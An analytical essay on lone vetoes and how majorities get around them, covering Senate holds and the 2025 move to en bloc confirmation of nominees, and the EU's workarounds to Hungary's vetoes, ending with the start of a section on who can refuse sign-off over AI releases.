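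Thune still needed 60 votes to limit debate on the resolution (cloture), and on 11 September the motion got 52. He had the Senate reconsider that vote and then claimed that a simple majority was enough. The presiding officer followed precedent and ruled against him, but the Senate overturned the ruling on appeal by 53 to 45. Democrats could not filibuster the appeal because Senate rules don't allow debate on one made at that point. On 17 September the Republicans did the same for the vote on the nominees themselves. The written rule did not change, but the Senate now reads it as requiring only a simple majority for such groups of nominees, as it has for most single nominees since 2013.

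The procedure that came out of this has two rounds, one for the resolution and one for the people listed in it.

| Step | What it requires | Time |
|---|---|---|
| The leader submits a resolution naming the nominees and objects to considering it at once | Nothing | Wait until the next day |
| Motion to take up the resolution | Simple majority, no debate | Moments, or one vote |
| Cloture on the resolution | Simple majority | Vote two session days after filing |
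| Debate, then a vote on the resolution | Simple majority | Up to 30 hours |
| Motion to take up all the named nominees | Simple majority, no debate | Moments, or one vote |
| Cloture on the nominees as a group | Simple majority | Vote two session days after filing |
| Debate, then one vote to confirm everyone | Simple majority | Up to 30 hours |

The leader objects to his own request because the objection makes the resolution wait a day on the Senate's calendar, after which a majority can call it up without debate.

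The first group, of 48 nominees, took ten days, from 8 to 18 September. Without shortcuts, the two rounds of debate on a group could last 60 hours. A single nominee can take two and a half hours under the ordinary procedure, so if opponents use every minute, a group saves time only when it has more than 24 nominees. The Congressional Research Service expects groups of dozens or even hundreds. The debate can also take up less time. In September senators agreed to let the first 30 hours run out over a weekend. Confirming the 48 nominees one by one would have taken 96 roll calls, while the Service expects a group to need about four.

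Republicans soon made the procedure routine. They confirmed more than 90 nominees together on 7 October 2025 (Senate Republican Leader's office, *President Trump's Senate-Confirmed Civilian Nominations*) and 49 more in May 2026, the fourth group by Fox News's count. The summer 2026 group moved at the usual pace. The Senate adopted the enabling resolution on 30 July (Quiñones, *Energy, environment nominees move closer to confirmation*, 2026), voted 50 to 44 for cloture on the nominees on 5 August (Voteview, *119th Congress > Senate > Vote 880*, 2026) and confirmed 74 people on 7 August (Los Angeles Times, *Senate confirms FEMA chief, clears more than 70 other Trump nominees*, 2026).

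### Would it have beaten the Tuberville hold?

The new procedure excludes federal judges, the 21 most senior executive posts, and nominations that the Senate keeps on the "Secretary's desk", which are mostly routine promotions of more junior officers. Any other nomination qualifies once it has a number on the Senate's calendar.

Generals and admirals do get calendar numbers. Congress.wiki's *Record* (2026) shows, for instance, that the Senate approved 41 of them under eight numbers on 12 May 2026. The wording of the precedents would therefore probably let a majority use the procedure for the kind of officers whose promotions Tuberville held up. Nobody appears to have tried this. The first group included several civilian officials of the Army and the Air Force but no officers, and the Senate has continued to approve promotions separately.

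If it does apply, a hold like Tuberville's would provide far less leverage today. In August 2023, confirming 273 officers one by one was estimated to take 689 hours. Confirming them as a group would take 60 hours of debate and a few votes, even if he refused every shortcut. Adding more officers would take almost no extra time, so he could no longer gain leverage by waiting for the list to grow.

However, the procedure helps whichever party controls the Senate, which may not be the president's. RedState's *White House* (2026) notes that Democrats will take over the majority in January 2027. They will then be able to stop a Trump nominee by never bringing the name to a vote, without any senator needing a hold. A hold will matter mainly when the majority wants the nominee confirmed.

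### What a hold can still win

Three months after the new procedure came in, two Democrats won a policy change with a hold. Senators Tammy Duckworth and Jacky Rosen were holding up Admiral Kevin Lunday, Trump's nominee to lead the Coast Guard. A new version of the service's policy called displays of swastikas and nooses "potentially divisive", which some Democrats thought played down what the symbols stand for. On 18 December Lunday, already the acting head, told all Coast Guard personnel that the service had removed the disputed passages, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025). Duckworth said she lifted the hold because of the reversal, Jewish Insider's *Lawmakers force Coast Guard to maintain ban on swastikas, nooses* (2025) reported. The Senate confirmed Lunday by voice vote that night and approved dozens of other nominees together by 53 to 43 (Breaking Defense's *Senate confirms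 Coast Guard's new top admiral, other key DoD officials* (2025)).

The majority could have confirmed Lunday over the senators' objection with a short wait and an hour or two of floor time, so the delay alone can't explain the concession. The administration gave up very little by changing the text, and defending the old version in public would have been embarrassing. Lunday also ran the service and could do something about the policy. The officers Tuberville held up had no power over the travel policy, and dropping it would have been a real defeat for the administration.

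A hold also works against people too junior for the majority to spend time on. In March 2026 Senator Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, announced that he would object to quick approval of promotions for three officers he considered unfit (*Wyden Places Hold on Three Military Officers Unfit For Promotions*, Senator Wyden's office). In two cases he cited alleged war crimes by units in which the men had served, and in the third an appearance on a podcast with extremist hosts. His office also told Military Times that the holds were a response to a reported decision by the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, to remove two Black and two female officers from a promotion list (*Senator stalls 3 'unfit' officer promotions in retort to Hegseth*, 2026).

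When the Senate approved its lists in May, the request left out one rear admiral and four nominations on the Secretary's desk, including two of Wyden's officers, Vincent Noble and Thomas MacNeil. The Senate confirmed everyone else on the lists. MacNeil, a Navy lieutenant commander, was still on the Senate's list of pending nominations in November, eight months after he was added. The list includes no reason for the wait. A majority could confirm him under the ordinary procedure, but few leaders would spend an afternoon of floor time on one mid-ranking officer. So holds still work fairly well against the nominees who matter least to the majority, but a senator can't get much in return for lifting one.

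The minority has also looked for weak points in the new procedure. A majority of a committee's members must be present when it approves a nominee, but many committees had long used voice votes, which leave no proof of attendance. In September 2025 senators objected on this ground to ten nominees for US attorney and sent 23 other nominees back to their committees. The Congressional Research Service thinks one such mistake could block a whole group of nominees, though that had not happened as of November 2025. Committees can avoid the problem by holding recorded votes, which take longer.

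### The EU's detours

The EU's governments have no equivalent single procedure. What they can do depends on whether they need a statement, money or a binding law.

| Way round | Who must agree | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The blocker leaves the room or abstains | The blocker | Useless if he wants to stop the decision |
| A statement by 26 leaders | The 26 | No legal force |
| National money outside the EU budget | Each government that pays | Slower and less certain |
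| Enhanced cooperation among a group | At least nine governments, and usually a qualified majority of the Council | Cannot change rules that need all 27 |
| Emergency, trade or energy powers | A qualified majority | The Court may annul the decision |
| A passerelle clause | All 27 leaders | Needs the blocker's own vote |
| Suspension of voting rights under Article 7 | All 26 other leaders, then a qualified majority of ministers | One ally can protect the blocker |

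The least confrontational method is to let the blocker step aside, as Orbán did in December 2023. The others give up nothing, and the blocker can still tell voters that he opposed the decision. But he also keeps his power to block, and Orbán could still veto every later stage of Ukraine's accession talks.

Constructive abstention, the formal version available in foreign policy, has similar limits. Governments have used it only twice, according to Kiorri's *Passerelles, Article 7, coffee breaks*. Cyprus abstained in 2008 when the EU launched a mission in Kosovo. In 2022 Ireland, Austria and Malta abstained on supplying weapons to Ukraine through the European Peace Facility, a fund outside the EU's ordinary budget. They did not want to pay for weapons but were willing to let others do so. A government that wants something in return for its vote has no reason to abstain, because the others could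 then go ahead without giving it anything.

### Going ahead as 26

When Hungary would not accept common language on Ukraine, the other leaders began to split their conclusions, the written statement issued after a summit. All 27 backed one text, and 26 backed another on Ukraine. Hungary then gained nothing by refusing to sign, since the others published what they wanted anyway. The drawback, Thu Nguyen of the Jacques Delors Centre told Kiorri, is that the EU looks unable to act as one. A statement also can't impose sanctions or spend money, so this method doesn't help with the decisions where a veto is worth most.

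When one member blocks joint funding, the others can pay from their national budgets. They were preparing to do this for Ukraine in January 2024, while Orbán was blocking €50 billion in aid. Each contributing government would have needed its own budget decision and, for loans, might have had to borrow on its own credit. Ukraine would have depended on up to 26 separate promises, and Hungary would have saved its share of the cost. But the plan was useful as soon as it was credible, because Orbán could then make the aid slower and more awkward but could no longer stop it.

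Enhanced cooperation is a more formal way for some members to act without the rest. Under the EU treaties, at least nine members may use the EU's institutions and procedures to adopt laws that bind only themselves. Outside foreign policy, the Council can authorise this by qualified majority. All members may join the discussions, but only the participants vote, so when a decision must be unanimous, only they have to agree. The participants also pay the costs, apart from administrative ones.

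EU leaders used this method in December 2025 for a €90 billion loan to Ukraine covering 2026 and 2027. The EU would borrow the money on the markets, guaranteed by its own budget, and Hungary, Slovakia and the Czech Republic would bear none of the cost. This should have removed Hungary's reason to object. But guaranteeing a loan from the EU budget requires a change to the long-term budget rules, which all 27 governments must approve. The 2022 loan had run into the same problem. Hungary accepted the plan in December, then moved to veto it a few months later. Nguyen called it the first case she knew of in which a government vetoed a decision after agreeing not to.

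The opt-out saved Hungary from paying, but one step still needed its vote, and the others had relied on its word. Any deal in which the blocker consents now and votes later has this weakness. Breaking its word also damaged Hungary's own position, because other governments would have less reason to offer concessions to a partner that might ask for more afterwards.

### Choosing a law that needs no veto

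Each EU law has to rest on an article of the treaties, and that article determines how governments vote. If a measure can rest on more than one article, the choice may determine whether a single government can veto it.

The other members can sometimes avoid a veto by passing a measure under a legal basis that doesn't require unanimity. EU sanctions need a unanimous foreign policy decision before the Council can adopt the detailed regulations by qualified majority, as Verfassungsblog's *A Legal Scalpel Instead of an Axe* explains. When the Commission wanted to end imports of Russian gas in 2025, it proposed the ban as a trade and energy law. A qualified majority could pass that together with the European Parliament, so Hungary and perhaps Slovakia would have no veto. This works only for measures that really concern trade or energy, so it would not help with a travel ban on Russian officials.

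The EU used a more controversial route for Russia's frozen central bank reserves. Article 122 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the EU lets the Council act by qualified majority in severe economic difficulties or other exceptional circumstances. Until December 2025 the freeze depended on sanctions that all 27 governments had to renew every six months, so one refusal could have let Russia take the money back. That month the Council used Article 122 to prohibit transferring the reserves to Russia, and the freeze no longer needed those renewals. Kiorri describes the step as a way to get Ukraine's loan past Hungary, but the €90 billion loan came from a separate agreement that leaders reached later that month.

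This probably took more leverage from Hungary than any of the other workarounds. A veto over a single decision can be used only once, but the renewals gave Hungary a chance to ask for something twice a year. Verfassungsblog describes Hungary repeatedly threatening to veto sanctions, then withdrawing the threat in return for concessions.

Lawyers disagree about whether Article 122 allows this. Defenders see it as ordinary flexibility in a real crisis. Critics reply that the article does not define an emergency, so a majority could declare one whenever it wanted to avoid a veto. The Court of Justice had not annulled any such decision when Kiorri wrote, though the number of challenges was growing. An annulment here could leave the governments needing the unanimous vote they had tried to avoid.

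### Why taking away a veto needs unanimity

The treaties contain two ways of removing a veto, and governments have not managed to use either against Hungary.

A passerelle clause lets the European Council move a subject from unanimity to qualified majority without rewriting the treaties. A general clause covers most subjects outside defence, and another covers non-military foreign policy. Both need the agreement of every leader, including the one whose veto the others want to get round. As Nguyen put it, "you can only end unanimity with unanimity." The general clause also lets any national parliament stop the change. Kiorri reports that governments have never used a passerelle clause since these clauses came into force in 2009.

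Abolishing the veto requires unanimity because governments joined the EU on the understanding that they could refuse certain decisions. If a majority could abolish that right, it could do so just before an important vote, and the right would protect no one. But this also lets a government that profits from its veto block any attempt to remove it.

Article 7 of the Treaty on European Union lets the other EU governments take away one government's vote as a punishment. The Council of the EU's *Article 7 procedures* describes a warning stage and a sanctions stage. A warning starts with a proposal from a third of the member states, the Parliament or the Commission. If the Parliament consents, four-fifths of the Council can then find a "clear risk" of a serious breach of EU values. For sanctions, the European Council must find unanimously, again with Parliament's consent, that the breach is serious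 and persistent. The accused government does not vote, so unanimity means the other 26. Ministers can then suspend some of the country's rights, including its vote, by qualified majority. The country must still obey EU law during the suspension.

Parliament started the procedure against Hungary in September 2018, and nearly seven years later the Council had not even issued the warning. In May 2025, 20 governments signed a declaration against Hungary's new anti-LGBT measures, one fewer than the 21 votes a warning would have needed. According to European Pravda's *Will Hungary lose its EU veto power and which countries oppose it* (2025), Bulgaria, Italy, Poland, Romania, Slovakia and Croatia did not sign. Some of these governments worried less about Orbán than about setting a precedent that might later be used against them.

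Because 26 votes are required, a single ally can protect the accused government. Two governments that both expect to be accused can protect each other indefinitely, and Nguyen thinks that more than one member risked having its rights suspended. But a lower threshold would also be dangerous, because a qualified majority that could find the breach as well as impose the penalty could silence an awkward member.

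A Verfassungsblog contributor suggests a smaller penalty. After finding a breach, the Council could suspend Hungary's vote only on sanctions against other countries, or even on one decision at a time, and Hungary could avoid suspension by abstaining. Governments that fear the full penalty would find this easier to accept. But all 26 other governments would still have to agree on the breach first, and one that was protecting an ally or worried about its own future could refuse.

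### How Hungary's blocks ended

The detours got round some of Hungary's objections but not all of them. The European Peace Facility was meant to refund governments for weapons they had sent to Ukraine. Hungary first held up €500 million of this money over OTP, its largest bank, and the blocked amount grew to €6.6 billion. Other governments could keep sending weapons at their own expense, so the block mostly hurt their own budgets, which may be why they never found a way round it. Hungary also stopped the EU from opening the first cluster, or group of subjects, in Ukraine's membership talks, which could not go ahead without its vote.

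Hungary's voters ended these blocks by replacing Orbán in April 2026. On 5 June the Kyiv Post, citing Hungarian media, reported that the new government had dropped its opposition to the €6.6 billion and, after an agreement on minority rights, to opening the first cluster (Zavadska (2026), in *Hungary Drops Final Veto, Clearing €6.6B EU Air Defense Package for Ukraine*). The money was expected to strengthen Ukraine's air defences, but officials still had to prepare the legal text and governments still had to approve it. The word "final" in the headline suggests that Hungary had already dropped its objection to the €90 billion loan.

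Péter Magyar's new government also got EU money, but later, when the Council unfroze the remaining €4.2 billion in October 2026. His government had adopted the anti-corruption reforms that had always been the condition for lifting the freeze.

There is less evidence of a bargain here than in December 2023, though the same two elements are present. Hungary gave up its vetoes about four months before the Council acted, and had no obvious way to take back its consent if the money didn't come. The reforms were also a separate change that others could check. Still, the same governments that had wanted Hungary's vote decided on the money, and Magyar had campaigned on getting the funds released. He had good reason to expect that cooperation on Ukraine would make the other governments friendlier. But neither the June report nor the account of the October decision describes a promise. The simplest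 explanation is that Hungarians elected a government that wanted to meet the EU's conditions and did not share Orbán's interest in obstructing Ukraine.

If that is right, the end of the blocks is weak evidence of how well the detours worked. The detours had reduced what Orbán could get by refusing, but he kept refusing until he lost office. Part of the reason may have been that a refusal could still please his voters after a detour in Brussels had made it ineffective.

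### Does a bypass also silence an honest objector?

A bypass works the same way whatever the blocker's reasons. The Senate's new procedure would defeat a senator who has found something alarming in a nominee's past, just as it would defeat one who wants an unrelated favour. An EU majority that has used Article 122 to get round Hungary's veto can also use it to get round Malta's.

Senators with honest objections to a nominee do lose something when the Senate votes on nominees as a group. Under unanimous consent, leaders left the disputed names out, as they did in May 2026. But a senator who distrusted one of August's 74 nominees had to persuade the majority to remove that name or vote against all 74. The Congressional Research Service suggests that senators may develop an informal way to ask for a separate vote, and amendments could in theory strike a name from the list, but both depend on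 the majority's goodwill.

However, a lone objector had less to lose than this suggests, because even before the new procedure a hold could only delay a nominee. The new procedure still takes about ten days, and the resolution names every nominee at the start. A senator with strong evidence can use that time to make it public and win over a few members of the majority. A senator whose evidence persuades nobody else would have lost the vote under the old procedure too.

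Lone objectors can also be wrong. Wyden's case against Noble, a Marine lieutenant colonel, rested partly on a 2007 newspaper report about a patrol in Afghanistan whose members had killed civilians. The government had decided at the time not to charge Noble. In August 2026 Wyden told the Senate that he was "correcting the record" and released his hold, according to the Congressional Record, and the Senate confirmed Noble that month. Noble had waited more than four months because of Wyden's objections, though nobody suggests that Wyden invented them. Wyden had already dropped his objection to the officer who appeared on the podcast.

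The EU's workarounds also differ in how much they harm honest objectors. Ireland, Austria and Malta did not want to pay for weapons, and abstaining let them avoid doing so. Enhanced cooperation and national funds likewise let an objector stay out while the others go ahead. A government concerned about its own money or conscience loses little from these methods, but one holding out for a concession loses nearly all its leverage. The methods therefore come close to separating the two kinds of objector without anyone having to judge motives.

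Staying out of a decision doesn't protect a government that thinks the decision would hurt everyone. A member that believes admitting a new country would damage the whole EU, for example, would still be in the same union as that country. Workarounds that bind the objector anyway, such as Article 122 or a change to the voting rule, hurt such a government most. The case for making these workarounds difficult is therefore strongest where staying out is impossible.

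Patrick Müller of the University of Vienna sees the opposite danger. He told Kiorri that if governments make deals with a blocker, they give others a reason to try the same thing. On this view, refusing to build a bypass lets members use the veto to raise money, so it doesn't preserve the veto for honest use. Something similar happened in the Senate, where members tolerated holds for decades and the majority overrode them wholesale only after a party had used its right to refuse against nearly everyone. Because their colleagues had objected to hundreds of nominees, senators with a serious objection to one lost some of their power.

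I think the objection is a good reason to prefer bypasses that leave the blocker free to stay out, and to keep those that override him slow and open to challenge in court, but a weaker reason to have no bypasses at all. The governments that hesitated over Article 7 were protecting the right to dissent, including their own, and for more than seven years their caution also protected Orbán's right to dissent.

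## When is a lone refusal a safeguard?

A procedure that bypasses every lone blocker also bypasses the ones who are right. How much that matters depends on how often a lone refusal protects something, and on whether anyone can tell such a refusal from an attempt to extract a favour. The US Senate had a good test case in 2026. From January to April, Thom Tillis, a Republican from North Carolina, refused to advance any nominee to the Federal Reserve until the Justice Department ended its criminal investigation of the central bank's chair, Jerome Powell.

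### One vote out of 24

President Trump had pressed the Fed for months to cut interest rates faster. In January Powell revealed that prosecutors had sent the Fed grand jury subpoenas about the far-over-budget renovation of its headquarters and what he had told Congress about it. Tillis thought the investigation was retribution for Powell's refusal. He announced almost at once that he would oppose every Fed nominee until the matter was "fully resolved", according to Bloomberg Government's *Powell Probe Stirs GOP Concern, Threat to Stop Trump Nominee*.

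Trump then chose Kevin Warsh, a financier and former member of the Fed's board, to succeed Powell, whose term as chair ended on 15 May. Tillis had no complaint about Warsh. In a statement on 30 January, he called Warsh "a qualified nominee" but repeated that he would vote against him (Office of Senator Thom Tillis, 2026).

Fed nominees go first to the Senate Banking Committee, which had 13 Republicans and 11 Democrats. All the Democrats opposed Warsh. If Tillis joined them, the vote would tie at 12 to 12 and the committee could not send Warsh to the full Senate, as Banking Dive explained.

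Tillis's power came from the party margin in the committee, not from a hold. A hold is only an objection to the Senate's fast procedure, and the majority leader, John Thune, could have overcome one on Warsh within days. Bloomberg Government's *Warsh’s Fed Nomination Clears First in Series of Senate Votes* (2026) reports that once Warsh reached the floor, senators voted 49 to 44 to advance him, with two Democrats in favour. In the committee, Republicans could not afford to lose a single vote. Any of the 13 could have done what Tillis did, but none could have blocked Warsh alone if one Democrat had supported him or Republicans had held one more seat. Medill, Northwestern University's journalism school, reported that Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, called its eventual vote the first on a Fed chair to split entirely by party. In a less partisan Senate, a single Republican would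 rarely have had this power.

Tillis also had less to fear than his colleagues because he was retiring in January 2027. *GOP senator blocking Warsh makes his stand on market stability* (Dennis, 2026) reported that some Republicans supported him but that he advised them not to join in, saying, "One thing all martyrs have in common, they're dead."

### How the investigation ended

In February, Tillis rejected a suggestion that the Banking Committee investigate Powell so that the Justice Department could stop investigating him, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tillis Rejects Idea for Clearing Path to Warsh Fed Confirmation* (2026).

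Meanwhile the Fed's board had gone to court, and in March Chief Judge James Boasberg of the federal district court in Washington quashed the subpoenas. A legal blog post, The Volokh Conspiracy's *Judge Concludes Grand Jury Subpoena to Fed Had Improper Purpose* (2026), reprints much of his opinion. He counted at least 100 statements in which Trump or his deputies attacked Powell and pressed him to lower rates, and he concluded that the subpoenas' "dominant (if not sole) purpose" was to make Powell give in or resign. The government's only reason for suspecting fraud was that the renovation had gone over budget, which Boasberg noted is common for buildings. Prosecutors could not say what was wrong with Powell's testimony. AP reported that one of them had admitted at a closed hearing that the government had found no evidence of a crime.

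The investigation continued after the ruling. Prosecutors asked Boasberg to reconsider, and he refused on 3 April, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *In Re Grand Jury Subpoenas*. Jeanine Pirro, the US attorney in Washington, promised to appeal. At Warsh's hearing on 21 April, Tillis still said he supported Warsh but would vote against him. Thune told reporters the same day that the sooner the administration finished with the investigation, the better. On 23 April Trump said he was open to an alternative, and the next day Pirro closed the case and left the renovation to the Fed's inspector general, its internal watchdog, according to Semafor's *Department of Justice drops criminal probe into Fed Chair Powell*.

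Tillis dropped his opposition on 26 April. He said the Justice Department had assured him that the case was closed and that only a criminal referral from the inspector general could reopen it. CBS News' *Tillis says he's prepared to move forward with Kevin Warsh's nomination* reported that any appeal would contest the judge's reasoning and would not be used to resume the investigation. Three days later the committee sent Warsh to the floor by 13 votes to 11.

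Nobody could enforce these assurances. Pirro said that she would "not hesitate" to restart the investigation if the facts warranted it, and the White House press secretary said the case was "not necessarily dropped", according to The Fiscal Times' *DOJ Drops Criminal Probe of Fed Chair Powell* (2026). Tillis couldn't take back his vote, but he also sat on the Judiciary Committee and had threatened to block Trump's choice for attorney general in the same way.

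The assurances have held so far. At the end of September the inspector general reported no evidence that Powell had committed a crime. Trump asked the attorney general, Todd Blanche, to decide what to do about Powell, and on 2 October Blanche said the Justice Department would not reopen the case, as Brown reported in *DOJ says it won't reopen probe into Fed's Powell* (2026).

Tillis's refusal probably determined when the case ended, though the case might well have collapsed later without him. By April the prosecutors had lost their subpoenas and had found no crime, so the administration gave up very little by closing it. Other Republican senators and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, were suggesting ways out, and the inspector general was already reviewing the renovation at Powell's own request. But the case stayed open for six weeks after the ruling, and the department closed it three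 days after the hearing. The other senators were pressing Trump because they wanted Warsh confirmed before 15 May, and only Tillis's refusal stood in the way.

### Why this looks like a safeguard, and why it might not be

Boasberg noted that most members of the Banking Committee, including a majority from each party, had said they did not think Powell had committed a crime. Most of the committee therefore shared Tillis's view, but only he was willing to act on it. The best argument for letting one person block a decision is that many people may see the same danger but each have a reason to keep quiet. In that case no one will object if the rule requires twenty objectors, but one person with little to lose can still stop the decision if a single objection is enough.

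The refusal also did little harm. Powell was still in office while Warsh waited, and the Senate took its first floor vote on Warsh four days before Powell's term ended, so the Fed lost at most a few days. The delay mattered most to the administration, which had the power to end it. Tuberville's hold, by contrast, mostly hurt officers who couldn't change the abortion travel policy he was fighting.

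It is still uncomfortable that a senator used his vote on one man to make prosecutors drop a case against another. Tillis could have done the same if Powell had been guilty, or a friend. Outsiders' main reason to trust his judgement is Boasberg's opinion, which came two months after Tillis made his threat.

A lone refusal also protects only what the blocker chooses to protect. Warren pointed out that the Justice Department had not dropped its investigation of another Fed governor, Lisa Cook. She also thought Warsh was the greater threat to the Fed's independence, because he would do what Trump wanted. Tillis disagreed, and his view prevailed because he had the deciding vote.

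### Three kinds of demand

A legitimate refusal does not always concern the thing awaiting approval. A *germane refusal* is an objection to the merits of the nominee or the decision, while linkage makes approval depend on something else. Real demands fall along a range between the two.

| Blocker | What the refusal blocked | Objection or demand | Who could meet it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schmitt, 2024 | One colonel's promotion | The colonel's views on diversity policy | The president, by withdrawing the name |
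| Tillis, 2026 | Every Fed nominee | End the investigation of the Fed's chair | The Justice Department |
| Hungary, 2026 | Parts of Ukraine's EU membership talks | Rights for Ukraine's Hungarian minority | Ukraine |
| Tuberville, 2023 | More than 400 promotions | End the Pentagon's abortion travel policy | The defence secretary |

Eric Schmitt, a Republican senator from Missouri, held up Air Force colonel Ben Jonsson's promotion to brigadier general because of Jonsson's stance on diversity, equity and inclusion policies, as Wentling reported in *Does blocking this Air Force colonel's promotion set a precedent?* (2024). Jonsson spoke fluent Arabic and had advised senior Pentagon leaders on Egypt and Jordan during the Arab Spring. Schmitt's objection was germane, since it was about Jonsson himself and promotion would give him more authority, but that didn't make it right. Wentling found people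 who worried that other senators would copy Schmitt. Officers who expect senators to scrutinize their opinions have a reason to keep those opinions to themselves.

Hungary's demand in 2026 was about the candidate too, but Hungary also had an interest of its own. In June Péter Magyar's new government reached an agreement with Kyiv on education, public administration, culture and the use of symbols for the ethnic Hungarians of Transcarpathia, in western Ukraine. The agreement became part of an EU–Ukraine action plan on minorities, and through it part of the first cluster of membership talks, which covers fundamental rights, democracy and the rule of law. Hungary's foreign minister, Anita Orbán, said that talks in that cluster would stop automatically if Ukraine failed to comply, according to Radio Svoboda's *Угорщина попередила про наслідки для України у разі невиконання домовленостей про меншини*.

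This was in some ways a model outcome. Membership talks are meant to settle subjects like minority rights, Ukraine could meet the condition by changing its own rules, and all 27 governments had accepted it as part of the process. Jarábik's *Friends on Ukraine's Terms?* (2026) described the result as a compromise that recognised a long-standing Hungarian concern.

But Hungary went on blocking other parts of the talks. Euronews' *Another Hungarian veto slows Ukraine's EU accession process* (2026) reported that in September Hungary made its backing for Ukraine's membership conditional on new minority-rights laws. Ukraine changed its minority-language rules, and Hungary then let half of the remaining clusters open and refused the rest. Two were still shut in late October, according to Zoria's *Ukraine's last two EU negotiation blocks stay shut* (2026). So the change of government in Budapest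 ended some of Hungary's vetoes, but not its veto on these clusters.

Hungary can fairly say that it has to insist on minority rights now because its influence will shrink once Ukraine is a member. The same is true of every membership condition. But the first cluster already has an automatic stop for minority rights, and the other clusters deal with different subjects. Keeping those closed adds pressure without adding a safeguard, unless Hungary has good reason to think the automatic stop won't work.

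A rule that allowed only objections to the nominee would have allowed Schmitt's hold and forbidden Tillis's refusal. A looser rule that allowed "related" demands would have allowed Tillis's refusal, but Tuberville's hold could have qualified too, because he was objecting to a Pentagon policy that the nominated officers would serve under.

A more useful test is whether the approval itself would cause or reward the harm. On Boasberg's reading, the investigation was meant to make Powell obey or give way to someone who would. By refusing to confirm a successor, Tillis withheld what the pressure was meant to win, though the connection was looser than this suggests because Powell's term was about to end anyway. Admitting Ukraine would bring its minority laws inside the EU. But neither promoting a general nor blocking the promotion affected the travel policy.

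### Small states and minority parties

The strongest defence of the EU veto comes from countries that expect to lose votes. Small member states see it as a last resort against larger ones, as Liboreiro reported in *11 EU countries demand end to 'obstructive' vetoes on foreign policy* (2026). Defenders add that a government outvoted on foreign policy must answer to its voters for a decision it opposed. A bad decision on sanctions could matter more to a small country next to Russia than to any of the governments that outvoted it.

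One reply is that majority voting already protects small states to some extent. A qualified majority needs 15 of the 27 governments, so the largest countries can't pass anything without many smaller ones. The veto also works against small states, because any other member can block a decision they badly need. None of the three Baltic states signed the September 2026 appeal to curb vetoes, although Hungary had repeatedly held up aid to Ukraine that they wanted. They evidently still thought the veto was worth having. Luxembourg, which is smaller than any of them, did sign the appeal.

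The replies don't fully rebut the defence. Fifteen governments can still agree on something that would badly hurt one country, and no voting threshold short of unanimity protects a country that is the only one that stands to lose. This is a good argument for a veto on vital interests, but a much weaker one for a veto that a government can use for any purpose.

In the Senate, the equivalent argument is that the minority party doesn't schedule votes or chair committees, so a hold is one of the few ways its members can make officials answer them. The Coast Guard's retreat over swastikas and nooses in 2025 shows that this can work. But one senator can place a hold that the minority as a whole doesn't want. In 2023, Republicans were in the minority and opposed the travel policy, yet enough of them were ready to help the majority get around Tuberville's hold.

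Requiring several senators, say five, to support a hold could protect the party without protecting the individual. That would probably have stopped Tuberville eventually, but it would also shut out a senator in Tillis's position, whose supporters are afraid to sign.

### Rules meant to tell the two apart

The lightest rule is to require disclosure. In 2011 the Senate tightened its disclosure requirement, giving a senator two session days to publish a notice of intent to object. The two days begin only after a colleague has objected on the floor on that senator's behalf. Leaders usually drop a request when they learn of a hold, so many holds never have to be disclosed. Disclosure still gives some protection against quiet favours, because a senator may not want to defend one in public.

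Requiring blockers to state their demands publicly does not deter those who want attention. Tuberville and Tillis both announced their demands before anyone could have required it. Publicity may even make a dispute harder to settle, because backing down from a public promise is harder.

Requiring written reasons makes blocking more work, but anyone can write down a reason, and it is harder to tell whether that reason is the real one.

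Boasberg's opinion shows how a court can judge the purpose of a subpoena. He held that a subpoena may have an improper purpose even if the information it seeks is relevant to a criminal investigation, so relevance alone was not enough for the prosecutors. He looked for the *dominant* purpose. The Fed first had to overcome a strong presumption that the grand jury was acting properly. After that, the more evidence there was of an improper purpose, the more evidence the government needed of a proper one.

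Hungary's veto of the €50 billion for Ukraine in December 2023 would probably fail that test, because Orbán's own political director had tied it to the release of Hungary's frozen money. The test would be much harder to apply to vetoes in general. The Fed's case rested on about a hundred public statements, and governments would say less in public if they expected a court to read their statements. The Advocate General was not persuaded by the European Parliament's claim that the Commission had misused its powers by releasing Hungary's money, because the claim lacked this kind of evidence. The EU treaties also keep most foreign policy decisions away from the Court of Justice, so the only judges of a blocker's reasons are the other governments, which want it to give in.

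Written reasons are probably more useful for establishing what would end a block. Hungary kept its veto on arms refunds even after Ukraine took OTP off its blacklist. If Hungary had stated in advance its reason and the condition that would satisfy it, others could at least have seen that the reason had changed. A stated reason also lets other people check the facts. In 2026, Senator Wyden stopped blocking a Marine officer's promotion after correcting what he had told the Senate about the officer.

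The September 2026 appeal aims directly at linkage. Its signatories were Austria, Belgium, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Romania, Spain and Sweden.

The eleven governments wrote to Kaja Kallas, the EU's foreign policy chief, and Liboreiro lists their five principles. They asked members to cooperate sincerely, to use constructive abstention instead of vetoing, and to stop linking foreign policy decisions to "substantially unrelated" matters. They also wanted to explore moving to qualified majority voting within the existing treaties, and they expected any government that blocks the move to give "substantiated vital reasons".

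They had in mind Orbán's decision earlier in 2026 to block the €90 billion loan to Ukraine, which he had already accepted, over a dispute with Kyiv about the Druzhba oil pipeline. Liboreiro calls that dispute unrelated, and most people would agree. But Orbán could have replied that Hungary should not help finance a government while the two were in dispute over Hungary's oil supply. The appeal names nobody to decide between those views and sets no penalty for a government on the losing side.

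The wording also doesn't cover demands that are relevant to the decision but still hard to defend. Euronews reported that in June 2022 Hungary made a last-minute demand to take Patriarch Kirill, the head of the Russian Orthodox Church, off an EU sanctions list. The names on the list are part of the sanctions decision, so a ban on linkage doesn't apply to that demand. A government that wants a favour can often ask for it in the same way.

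The signatories say that the legal framework for all five principles already exists and that governments only have to use it. That is true of abstention, which any government can already choose. Moving to majority voting would need the consent of all 27 governments, and the eleven that have signed are four short of the number needed even for a qualified majority. Until more sign, the appeal can embarrass a government that links unrelated matters. Embarrassment worked poorly on Orbán but might work better on a government that cares what its partners think.

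## Who can refuse sign-off over AI systems today?

Most of those who can refuse sign-off over an AI system today work for the company that makes it or sit on its board, so a refusal usually stops only that company's model. Outside evaluators gained much better access in the autumn of 2026, but they cannot stop a release. Public rules require approval for a few uses, such as acting on a biometric identification or building weapons that select their own targets.

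| Arrangement | Who may refuse | What then stops | Who bears the delay | Who can override |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | The chief executive and one senior officer; in one case also the board and a trust | Development or release of a model | Anthropic and waiting customers | The board, by changing the policy |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | The committee | Release of a model | OpenAI and waiting customers | Nobody named |
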